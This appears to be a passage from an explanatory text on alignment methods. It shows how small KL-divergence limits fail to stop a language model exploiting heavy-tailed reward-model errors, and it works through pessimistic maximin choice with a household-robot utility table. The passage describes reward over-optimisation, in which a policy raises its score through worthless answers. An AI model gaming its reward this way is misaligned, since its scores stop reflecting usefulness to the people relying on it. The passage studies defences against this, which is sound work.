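Keeping the KL divergence from the original model small does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the language model gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand adds about 10 to the average reward, but produces a KL divergence of only 0.006. Choosing the better of two answers produces a KL divergence about thirty times as large. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average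 reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence, even though they are no more useful than the original model.

Tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, found scores broadly consistent with light tails. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, but they were probably not independent of true utility, and the more reassuring theorem requires independence. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a larger allowance risks over-optimisation and a smaller one wastes data. Any such limit also rules out useful behaviour that is very different from what the system did before.

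### Pessimism over plausible utilities

A pessimistic agent keeps a set of plausible utility functions and judges each action by the one that rates it lowest. It takes the action with the best of these worst cases:

choose a to maximise min U(a), over every U in the set

Suppose the household robot has three plausible utility functions and can carry out a bold plan, carry out a modest one or do nothing.

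| | U₁ (probability 0.5) | U₂ (probability 0.4) | U₃ (probability 0.1) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold plan | 10 | 10 | −30 | 6 | −30 |
| Modest plan | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the average chooses the bold plan, while a pessimist chooses the modest one. Pessimism lowers the robot's expected utility by 1.2 units if the probabilities are right, but prevents a large loss if U₃ is much more probable than the designers thought. Quantilisers follow from the same principle, because they give the best worst case over every pattern of hidden harm that averages at most k in the trusted distribution.

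Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that supports pessimism in training language models. A system that maximises the best-fitting reward function can fail where one that maximises a pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds, as long as the comparisons cover the right kinds of answers.

The designers still have to decide which functions are plausible and put them on a common scale. If they leave out U₃, the pessimist chooses the bold plan. If they add a far-fetched function that gives −1 to any plan and 0 to doing nothing, the robot does nothing, however improbable that function is.
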